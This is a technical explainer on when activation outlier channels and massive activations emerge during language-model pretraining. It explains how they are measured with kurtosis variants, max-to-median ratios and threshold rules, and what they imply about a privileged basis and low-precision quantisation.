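# When activation outlier channels emerge during pretraining, and how they are measured

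## What is an outlier channel, and what would it say about a privileged basis?

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers that each layer updates in turn. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights in many small steps to improve its prediction of the next token. By the end, a few positions in those lists hold values tens or even thousands of times larger than the rest. Engineers care about these positions because they make low-precision arithmetic less accurate. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network's internal numbers represent, care because no position is special in the usual mathematical account of the architecture. Researchers can date the appearance of the large values by examining copies of a model saved at successive points in pretraining, though the date depends a good deal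 on what they measure.

### Tokens, channels and the residual stream

For a text of T tokens, the model produces T vectors of d numbers at each point in the network. These vectors form a table with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate. The numbers in the table are activations. A channel is one column, which papers also call a dimension, a feature or a neuron.

Nearly all current language models are transformers: stacks of layers, each with an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on every token separately. Neither block overwrites the table. Each computes an update and adds it, and the running table is the residual stream. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the step for one row h and one block F as

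h_new = h + F(RMSNorm(h)), where RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖.

RMSNorm, the normalisation layer, rescales the row to a fixed length, so the block receives the direction of h but not its size. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the row's entries. Both normally multiply each channel by a learned scale, which one can fold into the next weight matrix. The stream changes only when a block adds its output, so a large value from one block stays there until a later block cancels it.

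The plain feed-forward block multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁, applies a simple nonlinear function f to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix: f(xW₁)W₂. The vector in the middle is the hidden layer, usually three or four times as wide as the residual stream. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several gated versions, of which SwiGLU became the common one:

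(Swish(xW) ⊙ xV) W₂, where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sign ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. One branch, xV, is linear, and the other passes through Swish and acts as a gate. Their product is the SwiGLU hidden layer. The down-projection, W₂, maps it back to the residual stream. The block needs three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the number of hidden units by a third to keep the comparison fair. Predictions still improved, and Shazeer did not claim to know why. According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), SwiGLU is now standard in open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2.

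### Three things with one name

An outlier channel is a column whose values are large for many tokens. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) counted activations of magnitude 6 or more in a model with 6.7 billion parameters. There were about 150,000 per 2,048-token sequence across the whole network, all in six channels, and they affected about 75% of token positions. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) examined only the last layer of eight models and found 4 to 36 channels per model, out of several thousand, with extreme values on at least half of all inputs.

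A massive activation is a single cell of the table. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran short sentences through Meta's LLaMA2-7B and found at most four such cells among about 40,000. The largest had a magnitude of 2,622, compared with a median of 0.2. The cells lie in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Such tokens also tend to be sink tokens, which receive much of the attention but carry little content. Setting the four cells to zero cut average accuracy on a group of standard tests from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values instead did not change accuracy, so the cells act as constants that the model needs rather than as a record of what the text is about.

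A third phenomenon is spikes in the SwiGLU hidden layer, inside the feed-forward block and before the down-projection. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao et al., 2025) reports that in LLaMA2-7B, outliers in the layer outputs run from the shallow layers through the middle of the network, while those in the down-projection inputs occur only in a few shallow and deep layers. *Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs* (Fishman, Chmiel et al., 2024) reports that sporadic spikes appeared in a model of the same design only after about 200 billion tokens of training, and traces them to SwiGLU.

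Outlier channels and massive activations are distinct, at least in the two models where someone has checked. Sun, Chen and colleagues applied the criterion from *LLM.int8()* to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B and found 10 and 25 outlier channels respectively, none of which carried a massive activation. Hidden-layer spikes, however, do cause massive activations. In the second layer of LLaMA2-7B, An and colleagues found hidden units with unusually large input weights that respond very strongly to certain tokens. The down-projection then writes the result into channels 1415 and 2533. Sun, Canziani and colleagues similarly traced massive activations in several Llama and Qwen models to one or two early feed-forward blocks.

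The literature uses these names inconsistently. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines massive activations as a small number of channels with exceptionally large magnitudes, without restricting them to a few tokens. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes massive activations as the main obstacle to low-precision training and inference and cites Dettmers and colleagues, although their measurements concern channels that are large at most positions. The confusion matters for dating an onset because an activation of 2,000 at one token in a 2,000-token text dominates any record of the largest activation but adds only 1 to the average magnitude of its channel. Two studies of the same model could therefore correctly report different onsets if one tracks the largest activation and the other tracks channel averages.

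### The rotation argument

A privileged basis is a coordinate system that the architecture or the training makes special, so that single coordinates behave differently from random directions. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) give a reason not to expect one in the residual stream. Every block reads from the stream through one weight matrix and writes to it through another. Suppose we replace each row vector h in the stream with hR, where R is any rotation of the d-dimensional space. A block that read hM can now use the matrix RᵀM, because RRᵀ is the identity and so hR · RᵀM = hM. A block that wrote uN can write uNR. The model then computes the same function as before, although its residual stream activations have different values.

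Normalisation hardly disturbs this. Once its learned scales have been folded into the neighbouring matrices, RMSNorm only rescales each row according to its length, which a rotation preserves. LayerNorm is a small exception because it also subtracts the average of the row's entries, which depends on the choice of axes. To check the argument, Elhage and colleagues trained a model of about 200 million parameters with a normalisation that treats all axes alike, then rotated its weights. The change in loss was tiny compared with the baseline of 3.02 nats, and smaller than the difference between two random seeds.

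If no axis is special, the network should represent a feature, meaning some property of the text, along an arbitrary direction. A feature of length m then contributes about m/√d to each coordinate of a stream d channels wide, or m/64 when d is 4,096. At that width, the largest coordinate of a random direction is only about four times the typical one. Dettmers and colleagues reported channels up to 20 times larger than the others, and the largest massive activations are about 10,000 times the median, which are larger ratios than chance would produce.

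The finished model would work equally well in any rotated basis, so an outlier channel in the residual stream is evidence that something, probably the training process, has favoured particular coordinates. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attribute this to Adam, the usual optimiser, because it rescales each weight's update separately. They also proposed kurtosis as a way to detect heavy-tailed coordinates without an arbitrary threshold.

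Outlier channels show that their own axes are special, but they don't show whether the other axes are, so they are less clear evidence about the whole basis than the phrase "privileged basis" suggests. If five channels out of 4,096 are outliers, rotating the other 4,091 among themselves would leave those five unchanged. A special axis also doesn't have to represent a concept that a person would recognise. The last-layer channels that Macocco and colleagues studied have a real but crude function, which is mostly to push the model towards frequent words such as "the".

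The argument fails at its first step in the hidden layer of a feed-forward block, because that layer can't be freely rotated. Hidden unit i of a SwiGLU block is the product of the i-th entries of its two branches. Rotating the branches before multiplying them creates cross terms between different units, which no change to the down-projection can remove in general. We can reorder the units, or rescale the linear branch and undo the rescaling afterwards, but few other changes preserve the block's output. The hidden layer of a plain block also has a privileged basis, because the activation function f acts on each entry separately. Since we already know the basis is privileged in both cases, an outlier in the hidden layer only shows how strongly the model drives particular units.

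Gating lets those values get larger. Fishman and colleagues point out that ReLU, GELU and Swish, the usual choices for f, grow at most linearly for large inputs. A SwiGLU unit's output grows with the square of its input when its two input weight vectors point in the same direction, which long training can cause. If both branches receive 10, the unit outputs about 100, and if both receive 20, it outputs about 400.

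### Why one large channel is expensive

To save memory and time, engineers quantise activations, storing them as 8-bit integers. The common method divides each number by the largest absolute value in the group, multiplies by 127 and rounds, so the largest value sets the spacing between the values that can be stored. Dettmers's 2022 blog post *llm int8 and emergent features* gives the example of a vector whose entries mostly lie between −0.53 and 0.34, with one entry of −67. The spacing becomes 67/127, or about 0.53. Entries of −0.10, −0.23 and 0.08 round to zero, while −0.28 and −0.38 both become −0.53. The mean error for this vector is 0.12, compared with an average of 0.015 for vectors without outliers.

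Giving each channel its own scale would solve this, but it would rule out fast integer multiplication. A matrix product sums over channels, so the hardware can add integers and rescale afterwards only if all the channels of a token share one scale. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (Nrusimha, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) describes this constraint. A row of the activation table (a token) can have its own scale but a column (a channel) cannot, so an outlier channel damages nearly every row. With a scale per token, massive activations spoil the grid only for their own few tokens. They do harm wherever many tokens share a scale, which *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes for the cache of past keys and values that attention reads. Hidden-layer spikes cause trouble during training in 8-bit floating point,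 where a common method sets the scale from earlier iterations and so cannot adjust for a spike in advance. Fishman and colleagues saw such a run diverge after 220 billion tokens.

Deleting the outlier channels severely damages the model. Dettmers and colleagues found that zeroing at most seven of them raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 600–1,000%, compared with 0.1% for seven random channels. They instead kept the outlier channels in 16-bit arithmetic and quantised the rest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, simple 8-bit quantisation had raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, and the mixed scheme brought it back to 12.45. SmoothQuant, one of the alternatives that *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) reviews, moves part of the scale from the activations into the weights. Both methods are applied after training. Preventing outliers requires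 knowing when they form, and Nrusimha and colleagues conclude that prevention has to start early because outliers appear early.

### Checkpoint studies and the Pythia suite

Dettmers and colleagues used "emerging" to describe outliers that appear as model size increases, based on comparisons of finished models. A checkpoint study instead follows one model through training. The model's developers save its weights at successive training steps, and researchers then run each saved copy on the same inputs and record the same statistics. Nrusimha and colleagues, for example, trained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and ran its checkpoints on the same 500,000 tokens of web text. Because the inputs are fixed, any change in a channel comes from the weights. The onset is the first checkpoint at which a stated measure crosses a stated threshold, so the spacing of the checkpoints limits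 how precisely it can be dated.

Much of this work uses Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI built for such studies. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with residual streams from 512 to 5,120 channels wide. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) also includes a ninth size, with 14 million parameters. Within each version of the suite, all models train on the same data in the same order. Each model has 154 public checkpoints: step 0, the ten powers of two from 1 to 512, and every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000.

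Every step processes 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens. To convert, multiply thousands of steps by 2.1 to get billions of tokens.

| Pythia step | Tokens seen | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 million | under 0.01% |
| 128 | 268 million | 0.09% |
| 512 | 1.07 billion | 0.36% |
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 21 billion | 7% |
| 60,000 | 126 billion | 42% |
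| 143,000 | 300 billion | 100% |

Checkpoints are close together at the very start of training but soon become sparse, with none between steps 512 and 1,000, when the models trained on a billion tokens. Comparisons across sizes also need care, because Biderman and colleagues lowered the learning rate as the models grew, from 0.001 at 70 million parameters to 0.00012 at 12 billion. For models under a billion parameters, their batches were four to eight times the usual size, so these models received fewer weight updates per token than most. If outliers need a certain number of updates to grow, they will appear later in Pythia when measured in tokens than when measured in steps.

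The Pythia suite can show when outliers emerge in the residual stream, but its feed-forward blocks have no gate, so evidence about the SwiGLU hidden layer has to come from other models.

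## How does kurtosis detect outlier channels?

To date an onset, researchers need a number that rises when a few channels pull away from the rest, and the usual choice is kurtosis. For a list of numbers x₁, …, x_d, kurtosis is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average second power:

K = [(1/d) Σ xⱼ⁴] / [(1/d) Σ xⱼ²]².

Multiplying the whole list by a constant leaves K unchanged, so activations that get larger everywhere are not counted as outliers. The fourth power makes K very sensitive to extremes, since an entry ten times the typical size adds as much to the numerator as 10,000 typical entries. K is 1 for a list of ones and minus ones, about 3 for samples from a Gaussian (the bell curve), and d for a list with a single non-zero entry.

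### Why a random direction has a kurtosis of about 3

To use kurtosis to test for a privileged basis, Elhage and colleagues calculated the value they would expect if the model represents each feature along a random direction.

The standard way to draw a random direction in d dimensions is to draw d independent Gaussian numbers and rescale the resulting vector to length 1. This works because the Gaussian is the only distribution with independent coordinates that is the same in every direction. The entries of a random direction therefore behave like Gaussian samples, up to a common scale. A token's activation vector is a weighted sum of the directions of the features present, and a weighted sum of independent Gaussians is also Gaussian. If the feature directions are random, the entries of the activation vector should look Gaussian too, with a kurtosis of about 3.

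The exact expectation is slightly lower. For a random vector of length 1, the expected value of xⱼ⁴ is 3/(d(d+2)), while the average of the xⱼ² is always 1/d. The expected kurtosis is therefore

[3/(d(d+2))] / (1/d)² = 3d/(d+2).

This is 2.995 for the 1,280-channel model that Elhage and colleagues tested, and 2.988 for a model with 512 channels. The kurtosis of individual vectors varies around this value with a standard deviation of about √(24/d), or 0.14 at 1,280 channels, so Elhage and colleagues averaged over many tokens. They found that the layers of their model were far from Gaussian.

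They then applied one fixed random rotation to the same activations and computed the kurtosis again. It came out almost exactly 3. This is a good control because a rotation preserves the length of every vector and the angle between every pair of vectors. The only thing it changes is how the vectors line up with the axes, so the alignment must have produced the high values. (Models that they trained with a rotation between the stream and the blocks also had a kurtosis of about 3 in the stream.)

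*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3. If the d coordinates are independent and equally heavy-tailed, mixing them with a dense orthogonal matrix shrinks the excess roughly in proportion to 1/d. This is because each new coordinate is a weighted sum of all the old ones, and sums of many independent numbers tend towards a Gaussian. A real outlier channel violates the assumption of equal tails, but rotation still removes it because a vector that points almost entirely along one axis ends up pointing in a random direction.

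A kurtosis clearly above 3 implies a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule one out. For example, if every channel carried its own feature, the basis would be about as privileged as it can be, yet the kurtosis would still be 3 if the features took Gaussian values. Elhage and colleagues mention this case but think it unlikely, because they expect many features to be sparse, meaning absent from most tokens, and sparse features have heavy-tailed values.

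Kurtosis also gives no information about special directions that do not lie along a coordinate axis. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) argues that the model's own prediction defines a privileged frame in the residual stream, distinct from the coordinate-axis basis that Elhage and colleagues described. Such a direction would usually span many channels, so it could be very important to the model's computation and still leave the kurtosis near 3.

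High kurtosis for each token also doesn't show that the same channels are large every time. If each token had one large channel, but which channel it was depended on the token's content, every row of the activation table would have high kurtosis and no column would stand out. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) therefore reports two numbers. The first, excess kurtosis, measures how extreme the values are. The second is a ratio, which is used to check whether particular channels stay large across tokens. It is calculated by averaging the absolute activations in each channel, then dividing the largest average by the median average. In a standard transformer with 160 million parameters, the excess kurtosis was 81 and the ratio was 34, so the large values in that model belonged to fixed channels.

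### Three formulas with the same name

Elhage and colleagues compute per-token kurtosis by taking the kurtosis across each token's channels and averaging over tokens. Each token counts equally, regardless of its vector's norm.

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, average over tokens first. For n tokens, they compute the root-mean-square activation of each channel j,

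sⱼ = √[(1/n) Σₜ xₜⱼ²],

and then put the d values s₁, …, s_d into the formula for K. The result, channel-RMS kurtosis, is 1 when all channels are equally large and approaches d when one channel dwarfs the others. A channel has to be large over the sample as a whole to affect it, which is closer to the definition of an outlier channel. The sign of the activation does not matter, so a channel that alternates between +10 and −10 counts as large.

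Pooled excess kurtosis treats all the entries of a tensor (a table of activations or weights) as one list, regardless of token or channel. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) subtract the mean, compute the kurtosis and subtract 3, so that a Gaussian scores 0. They study training in NVFP4, a 4-bit number format that scales numbers in small blocks, so they also compute excess kurtosis for blocks of 16 × 16 entries. A block's kurtosis can be much higher than the whole tensor's. An activation of 3 is unremarkable in a tensor whose typical entry is about 1, but in a block whose other 255 entries are all 0.1 or −0.1, it gives an excess kurtosis of about 150. In models with linear attention, which needs less compute than the usual kind, Dong and colleagues found moderate kurtosis for whole tensors but spikes in individual blocks.

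Pooling has a serious drawback for questions about a privileged basis, because it also picks up differences in length between the tokens' activation vectors. Suppose every token's vector points in its own random direction, but half of the vectors are three times as long as the others. No axis is special, yet the pooled excess kurtosis is 1.9, and rotating the activations doesn't change it.

| Measure | Numbers compared | Baseline | Ceiling |
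|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token kurtosis | The d channels of one token, then averaged over tokens | About 3 for a random direction | About d |
| Channel-RMS kurtosis | The d root-mean-square channel sizes | 1 for equal channels | d |
| Pooled excess kurtosis | All N entries of a tensor or block | 0 for a Gaussian | About N − 5, or 251 for a 16 × 16 block |

A reported kurtosis of 3 could therefore mean no detectable alignment if it was computed per token, channels of clearly unequal size if it was computed from channel RMS values, or tails well beyond a Gaussian's if it was computed over pooled activations. Subtracting 3 converts kurtosis to excess kurtosis within one variant, but no formula converts between variants, because they average the activations in different orders.

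Recent papers compute kurtosis in other ways. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) averages the kurtosis of whole activation tensors over all layers. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) computes channel-level kurtosis from 128 samples and weights each layer by its number of parameters. *Train Less, Infer Faster* (2026) first averages the signed activations over all tokens, so a channel that alternates between +10 and −10 would average to zero. The paper describes this as a simplification, used because computing kurtosis for each token takes much more time and memory. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) instead reuses the channel-RMS formula of He and colleagues unchanged, but applies it to image models.

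### More outliers can mean a lower kurtosis

Take a layer in which k channels have size M and the other d − k have size 1. Substituting these into the channel-RMS formula gives

K = d(kM⁴ + d − k) / (kM² + d − k)².

As M grows, the terms without M become negligible. The numerator approaches dkM⁴ and the denominator approaches k²M⁴, so K tends to d/k. In a stream of 4,096 channels, one very large outlier gives a kurtosis near 4,096, six give about 683, and 64 give 64. Once the outliers dominate, adding more of them lowers the kurtosis. If a model's kurtosis drops late in training, its outlier channels may be shrinking, or other channels may be growing to a similar size.

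With outliers of moderate size, the kurtosis rises before it falls. For channels 20 times the typical size in a stream of 4,096:

| Outlier channels | Channel-RMS kurtosis |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33 |
| 6 | 94 |
| 10 | 100 |
| 64 | 48 |

The peak comes at roughly k = d/M², where the outliers together hold about as much squared activation as all the other channels. Very different layers can therefore have the same kurtosis. A value of 33 can come from one channel 20 times larger than its neighbours or from 124 channels far larger than the remaining 3,972. Ji and colleagues note that excess kurtosis does not uniquely characterise a distribution, and in their experiments they use it alongside histograms and another measure of distance from a Gaussian.

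Width complicates comparisons between models. The maximum kurtosis is 512 in the narrowest of the eight main Pythia models and 5,120 in the widest, so a single dominant channel can score ten times as high in the wider one. A moderate outlier, however, scores lower in the wider model because there are more ordinary channels to outweigh it. For example, one channel 20 times the typical size gives a kurtosis of 99 at width 512 but only 28 at width 5,120. With a fixed kurtosis threshold, the measured onset could therefore come later in the wider model even if the outliers grew identically in both.

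Dividing the kurtosis K by the layer's width d gives the sum of the squares of the channels' shares of the total squared activation. That sum can't exceed the largest share, so the largest channel holds at least K/d of the total. He and colleagues measured a peak kurtosis above 1,000 in one layer of a model 2,048 channels wide, so at that peak a single channel held at least 48% of the layer's squared activation.

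### Values between 1 and 3

A channel-RMS kurtosis above 1 shows that the channels differ in size, but not that the basis is privileged. Suppose that every token's vector is a multiple of the same random direction v. Each channel's root-mean-square activation is then proportional to |vⱼ|, so the channel-RMS kurtosis equals the kurtosis of v, which is about 3, even though v has no special relation to the axes.

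He et al. derive how kurtosis depends on the correlation between tokens. For Gaussian activations with independent channels and a correlation ρ between any two tokens, the kurtosis is 1 + 2ρ² when there are many tokens. This gives 1 for unrelated tokens, 1.5 for a correlation of 0.5 and 3 when all tokens point the same way. The correlation can be high in trained models. In the layer whose kurtosis passed 1,000, the average correlation between tokens peaked above 0.8. A correlation of 0.8 would by itself produce a kurtosis of only 2.3, so the rest must come from alignment with the axes.

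The limit of 3 does not depend on the Gaussian assumption. Take activations with any pattern of correlations and give the whole pattern a random orientation. The expected channel-RMS kurtosis is then

[d/(d+2)] · (1 + 2/r),

where r is the effective number of directions over which the activations spread. It is 1 if all tokens lie on one line and d if they spread evenly. The result always lies between 1 and 3d/(d+2), so a value well above 3 is good evidence of a privileged basis, while a value between 1 and 3 is uninformative on its own. The way to interpret a value in that range is to rotate the activations at random and measure again. If the kurtosis falls from 1.5 to 1.01, the axes were special, and if it stays near 1.5, there is no evidence that they were.

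This affects how to read claims that a training method prevents outliers. He and colleagues trained 125-million-parameter models with different architectures and optimisers, and the models' average kurtosis across layers ranged from 1.2 to 61.4. The model at 1.2 had channels of nearly equal size, and 8-bit quantisation barely harmed it. But its basis may still have been privileged, because channels of equal size can carry separate features.

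### Centring, normalisation and sample size

Some versions of kurtosis subtract a mean before taking powers. If every entry of a vector is 1 plus a standard Gaussian number, the uncentred kurtosis is 2.5 and the centred kurtosis is 3. He et al. leave their measure uncentred for simplicity. When they subtracted the mean across channels as a check, the curves over training looked much the same, as expected when a few large values dominate the fourth power. Subtracting each channel's own mean over tokens could change the result far more. For example, a channel that equals 50 for every token is an extreme outlier, but subtracting its mean sets it to zero.

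Channel-RMS kurtosis also depends on whether it is measured before or after the normalisation layer. For example, a stream of 4,096 channels might carry 2,000 tokens, with ordinary activations of about 1 and a single massive activation of 10,000. Before normalisation, the massive activation raises its channel's root-mean-square activation to 224 and the kurtosis to about 3,500. RMSNorm then rescales every token to the same length, which reduces the massive activation to 64 and the kurtosis to almost exactly 1. This rescaling doesn't affect per-token kurtosis. He and colleagues measured the raw stream in their smaller code-trained models and the output of the normalisation layer in the larger models they trained on books, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. The peak above 1,000 comes from the larger models, so unless the layer's learned scales inflated it, it must reflect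 a channel that was large for many tokens.

Small samples bias kurtosis upward and can miss rare extremes. If tokens are unrelated and every channel has the same true size, the calculation by He and colleagues gives an expected kurtosis of 1 + 2/n rather than 1, so ten tokens yield 1.2. A single token yields 3, because channel-RMS and per-token kurtosis are then the same. This bias is negligible with a few thousand tokens, but rare extremes remain a problem. If a massive activation occurs at one token in 2,000, a random sample of 500 tokens will miss it 78% of the time.

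Measured kurtosis also depends on the length of the test sequences, because massive activations tend to occur at the first token. Suppose a model has 4,096 channels in its stream, one channel dominates the first token of every sequence, and all other tokens look random. The average per-token kurtosis is then about 35 with sequences of 128 tokens and about 5 with sequences of 2,048. A study can avoid a false trend by running every checkpoint on the same tokens, but two studies of the same model with different sequence lengths could still report values that differ by a factor of seven.

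## What do max-to-median ratios and threshold counts measure?

Kurtosis summarises a whole layer in one number, and very different sets of channels can produce the same value. In many studies, researchers instead divide the largest activation by a typical one, or count the channels that exceed a threshold. These measures are more direct and easier to interpret, but researchers define them in several ways, so a model can meet one version of a rule and fail another.

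### Dividing the largest activation by the median

He and colleagues use a max-to-median ratio alongside kurtosis. For token t, it is

Rₜ = maxⱼ |xₜⱼ| / medianⱼ |xₜⱼ|,

where j runs over the token's channels. They usually average Rₜ over tokens, but mention the median and the maximum as alternatives. The ratio is 1 if all channels have the same magnitude. Unlike kurtosis, it has no upper limit.

He and colleagues argue that an outlier measure should ignore the activations' overall scale, because low-precision arithmetic loses accuracy when a few channels are much larger than the others, whatever their absolute size. Multiplying a token's vector by a constant leaves Rₜ unchanged, so Rₜ is the same before and after an RMSNorm layer without learned scales, unlike channel-RMS kurtosis.

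The natural baseline is again a random direction. Half of all Gaussian samples are within 0.67 standard deviations of zero, and the largest of 4,096 samples is typically about 3.8 standard deviations away. A random direction therefore has a max-to-median ratio of about 5.7 at width 4,096, and about 4.8 at width 512. Width affects this ratio much less than it affects kurtosis. If one channel is 20 times larger than all the others, the ratio is 20 at any width.

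The max-to-median ratio depends only on the largest activation and the median. If one channel is 20 times the typical size, the ratio is 20, and it stays at 20 when 63 more channels grow to that size. The ratio doubles if the ordinary channels shrink by half, even though the outlier hasn't grown. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes a small model in which the ratio kept rising while the largest activation was shrinking.

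The median can also be a poor baseline inside a feed-forward block. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, more than half of the hidden units may be zero for a given token. The median is then zero and the ratio is undefined. In a SwiGLU hidden layer, the gate can make many entries close to zero, which lowers the median and raises the ratio even if no unit is unusually large.

### One token or the whole layer

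Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues calculate the ratio over a layer's whole hidden state, dividing the largest absolute activation at any token by the median over all tokens and channels. They average the ratio over ten text sequences, which seem to be enough for this purpose because the standard error is about 2%.

The whole-layer and per-token ratios can differ enormously. Suppose a sequence has 2,048 tokens in a stream of 4,096 channels, and the first token has one activation 10,000 times the median while everything else looks Gaussian. The whole-layer ratio is 10,000. The per-token ratio has a median of about 6 over tokens, a mean of about 11, and a maximum of 10,000. If instead one channel were 100 times the typical size at every token, all four figures would be close to 100. A large gap between the mean and the maximum over tokens therefore suggests massive activations rather than outlier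 channels.

The whole-layer ratio is also weaker evidence of a privileged basis because, like pooled kurtosis, it is affected by differences in length between token vectors. Suppose the first token's vector is 1,000 times longer than the others but points in a random direction. No axis is special, yet the whole-layer ratio is about 5,700, while the per-token ratio stays at about 5.7.

Whether a model counts as having massive activations can depend on which median is used. Sun, Chen and colleagues call an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and "at least or around 1,000 times" the median magnitude of its hidden state, which in their notation covers all tokens. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* applies the rule to 24 recent models, but takes the median over the channels of a single token. Twenty models pass. Qwen2.5-1.5B fails despite a peak of 7,968,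 because the median at the peak token is 13.9 and the ratio is only about 570. The paper also estimates that 90% of the activations in that layer are below 1.37. The whole-layer median must therefore be below 1.37 too, which puts the ratio above 5,800, so the model should pass under the original definition.

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* computes the ratio from the largest and median channels of the sink token only. It identifies that token as the position with the largest activations instead of assuming that it comes first. The paper attributes its ratio to Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues, but they take the median over every token. If the sink token has larger ordinary activations than its neighbours, as the peak token in Qwen2.5-1.5B does, the sink-token ratio will be much lower than the all-token ratio.

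### Isolation and the size of the token

A high ratio doesn't show whether the largest channel belongs to a distinct group. It could just be the end of a smooth range. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* therefore also reports isolation. Sort the sink token's channels by magnitude, so that s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ s₃ and so on. Isolation is the largest ratio between neighbours in this list:

isolation = maxᵢ (sᵢ / sᵢ₊₁).

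Suppose the median is 1, the largest channel values are 400, 390, 380, 20 and 19, and the rest decline smoothly. The max-to-median ratio is 400 and the isolation is 380/20, or 19, with three channels above the gap. If the values instead run 400, 360, 325, 290 and so on down to 1, the ratio is still 400 but the isolation is only about 1.1.

Sun and colleagues report a wide gap in one layer of LLaMA2-13B, where the largest activations were 1,264, 781, 51 and 50.5. The top two were both at the first token, so isolation at that token was at least 781/51, or about 15. In Pythia-410M, isolation reached about 17 by the end of training and was still rising long after the max-to-median ratio had largely settled, so the two measures would give different dates for when outliers emerge.

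The paper computes isolation over only the 15 largest channels. This avoids spurious gaps among the smallest values, where 0.002 may follow 0.02. But isolation would then miss a group of 20 outliers of similar size, because the gap would come after the twentieth channel.

Neither number gives the absolute size of the activations. For that, the paper uses the sink token's root-mean-square,

rms(x) = √[(1/d) Σⱼ xⱼ²],

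which is the quantity by which RMSNorm divides. It also affects training, because gradients, the signals that tell the optimiser how to change the weights, shrink in proportion to 1/rms as they pass backwards through a normalisation layer.

The root-mean-square doesn't measure how concentrated a token's activations are. In a stream of 4,096 channels, a root-mean-square of 10 could come from one channel at 640 with the others near zero, or from every channel at 10. The max-to-median ratio distinguishes these cases. In a model with 51 million parameters, removing the largest channel reduced the sink token's root-mean-square by only about 5%, so that channel held roughly 10% of the token's squared length.

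### Six rules for counting outliers

Counting a model's outliers requires a cut-off. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) gives an early rule, used on BERT, a family of models that Google trained to fill in missing words. A recent rule comes from *Which the Eye Fears* (Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues, 2026), which examines why later layers don't cancel massive activations. The last column of the table gives the largest share that each rule could select, which follows from the definitions.

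| Source | What counts as an outlier | Purpose | Maximum share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kovaleva and colleagues | A channel whose LayerNorm scale and bias are both at least 3 standard deviations from their means, in at least half of the layers | Finding weights that BERT cannot do without | 2/9 of channels |
| Dettmers and colleagues | A channel with magnitude 6 or more in at least 25% of layers and at least 6% of token positions | 8-bit quantisation | No limit |
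| Sun and colleagues | A single activation above 100 and at least or around 1,000 times the median | Identifying massive activations | Under half of activations |
| Nrusimha and colleagues | A channel whose mean absolute value is over 6 times the mean of all the layer's input activations | Comparing layers during training | Under 1/6 of channels |
| Macocco and colleagues | A channel whose median absolute activation is in the top 1% of all the layer's activations | Explaining what last-layer outliers do | 2% of channels |
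| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | A channel that ever exceeds 5 times its token's median, in any layer or text | Comparing how layers read and write channels | No limit |

Dettmers and colleagues chose a magnitude of 6 because treating everything above it as an outlier was enough to stop quantisation from harming their models. They adjusted the layer and token requirements until exactly one channel qualified in their smallest model, which has 125 million parameters, so the count of one in that model results from how they set the rule and is not a finding. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* describes this as a "6σ" rule, but the threshold is a magnitude of 6, not six standard deviations. The two are nearly equal when a token's activations have a root-mean-square of 1, as they do just after a normalisation layer without learned scales.

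The 6% requirement excludes most massive activations, since one token in a 2,048-token text is 0.05% of positions. But in a 16-token sentence, one token is 6.25% of positions, so a massive activation could make its channel qualify. Sun and colleagues used texts of 4,096 tokens when they applied the rule to LLaMA2, and also required the channel to qualify in more than 90 of 100 texts.

Nrusimha and colleagues call their definition "somewhat arbitrary" but say that similar rules give similar results. They preferred a relative threshold because it allows comparisons between layers. A random direction almost never triggers their rule. If every token in their 1,920-channel model pointed in the same random direction, the chance of even one channel qualifying would be about 0.3%. However, extreme outliers raise the mean and can hide smaller ones. In a layer where ordinary channels average 1, a channel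 averaging 10 qualifies. If another channel then grows to 2,000, the layer's mean rises to about 2 and the threshold to about 12, so the channel averaging 10 no longer qualifies.

The rule that Kovaleva and colleagues used needs no text, because it examines weights rather than activations. In BERT, each layer ends with a LayerNorm, whose learned scale and bias directly shape the output. They had to loosen the rule for two of their six models, requiring only a third of layers for BERT-large and two standard deviations for RoBERTa. It does not carry over to the residual stream of Pythia or Llama, where normalisation comes before each block and its output never enters the stream directly. (RMSNorm usually has no bias at all.)

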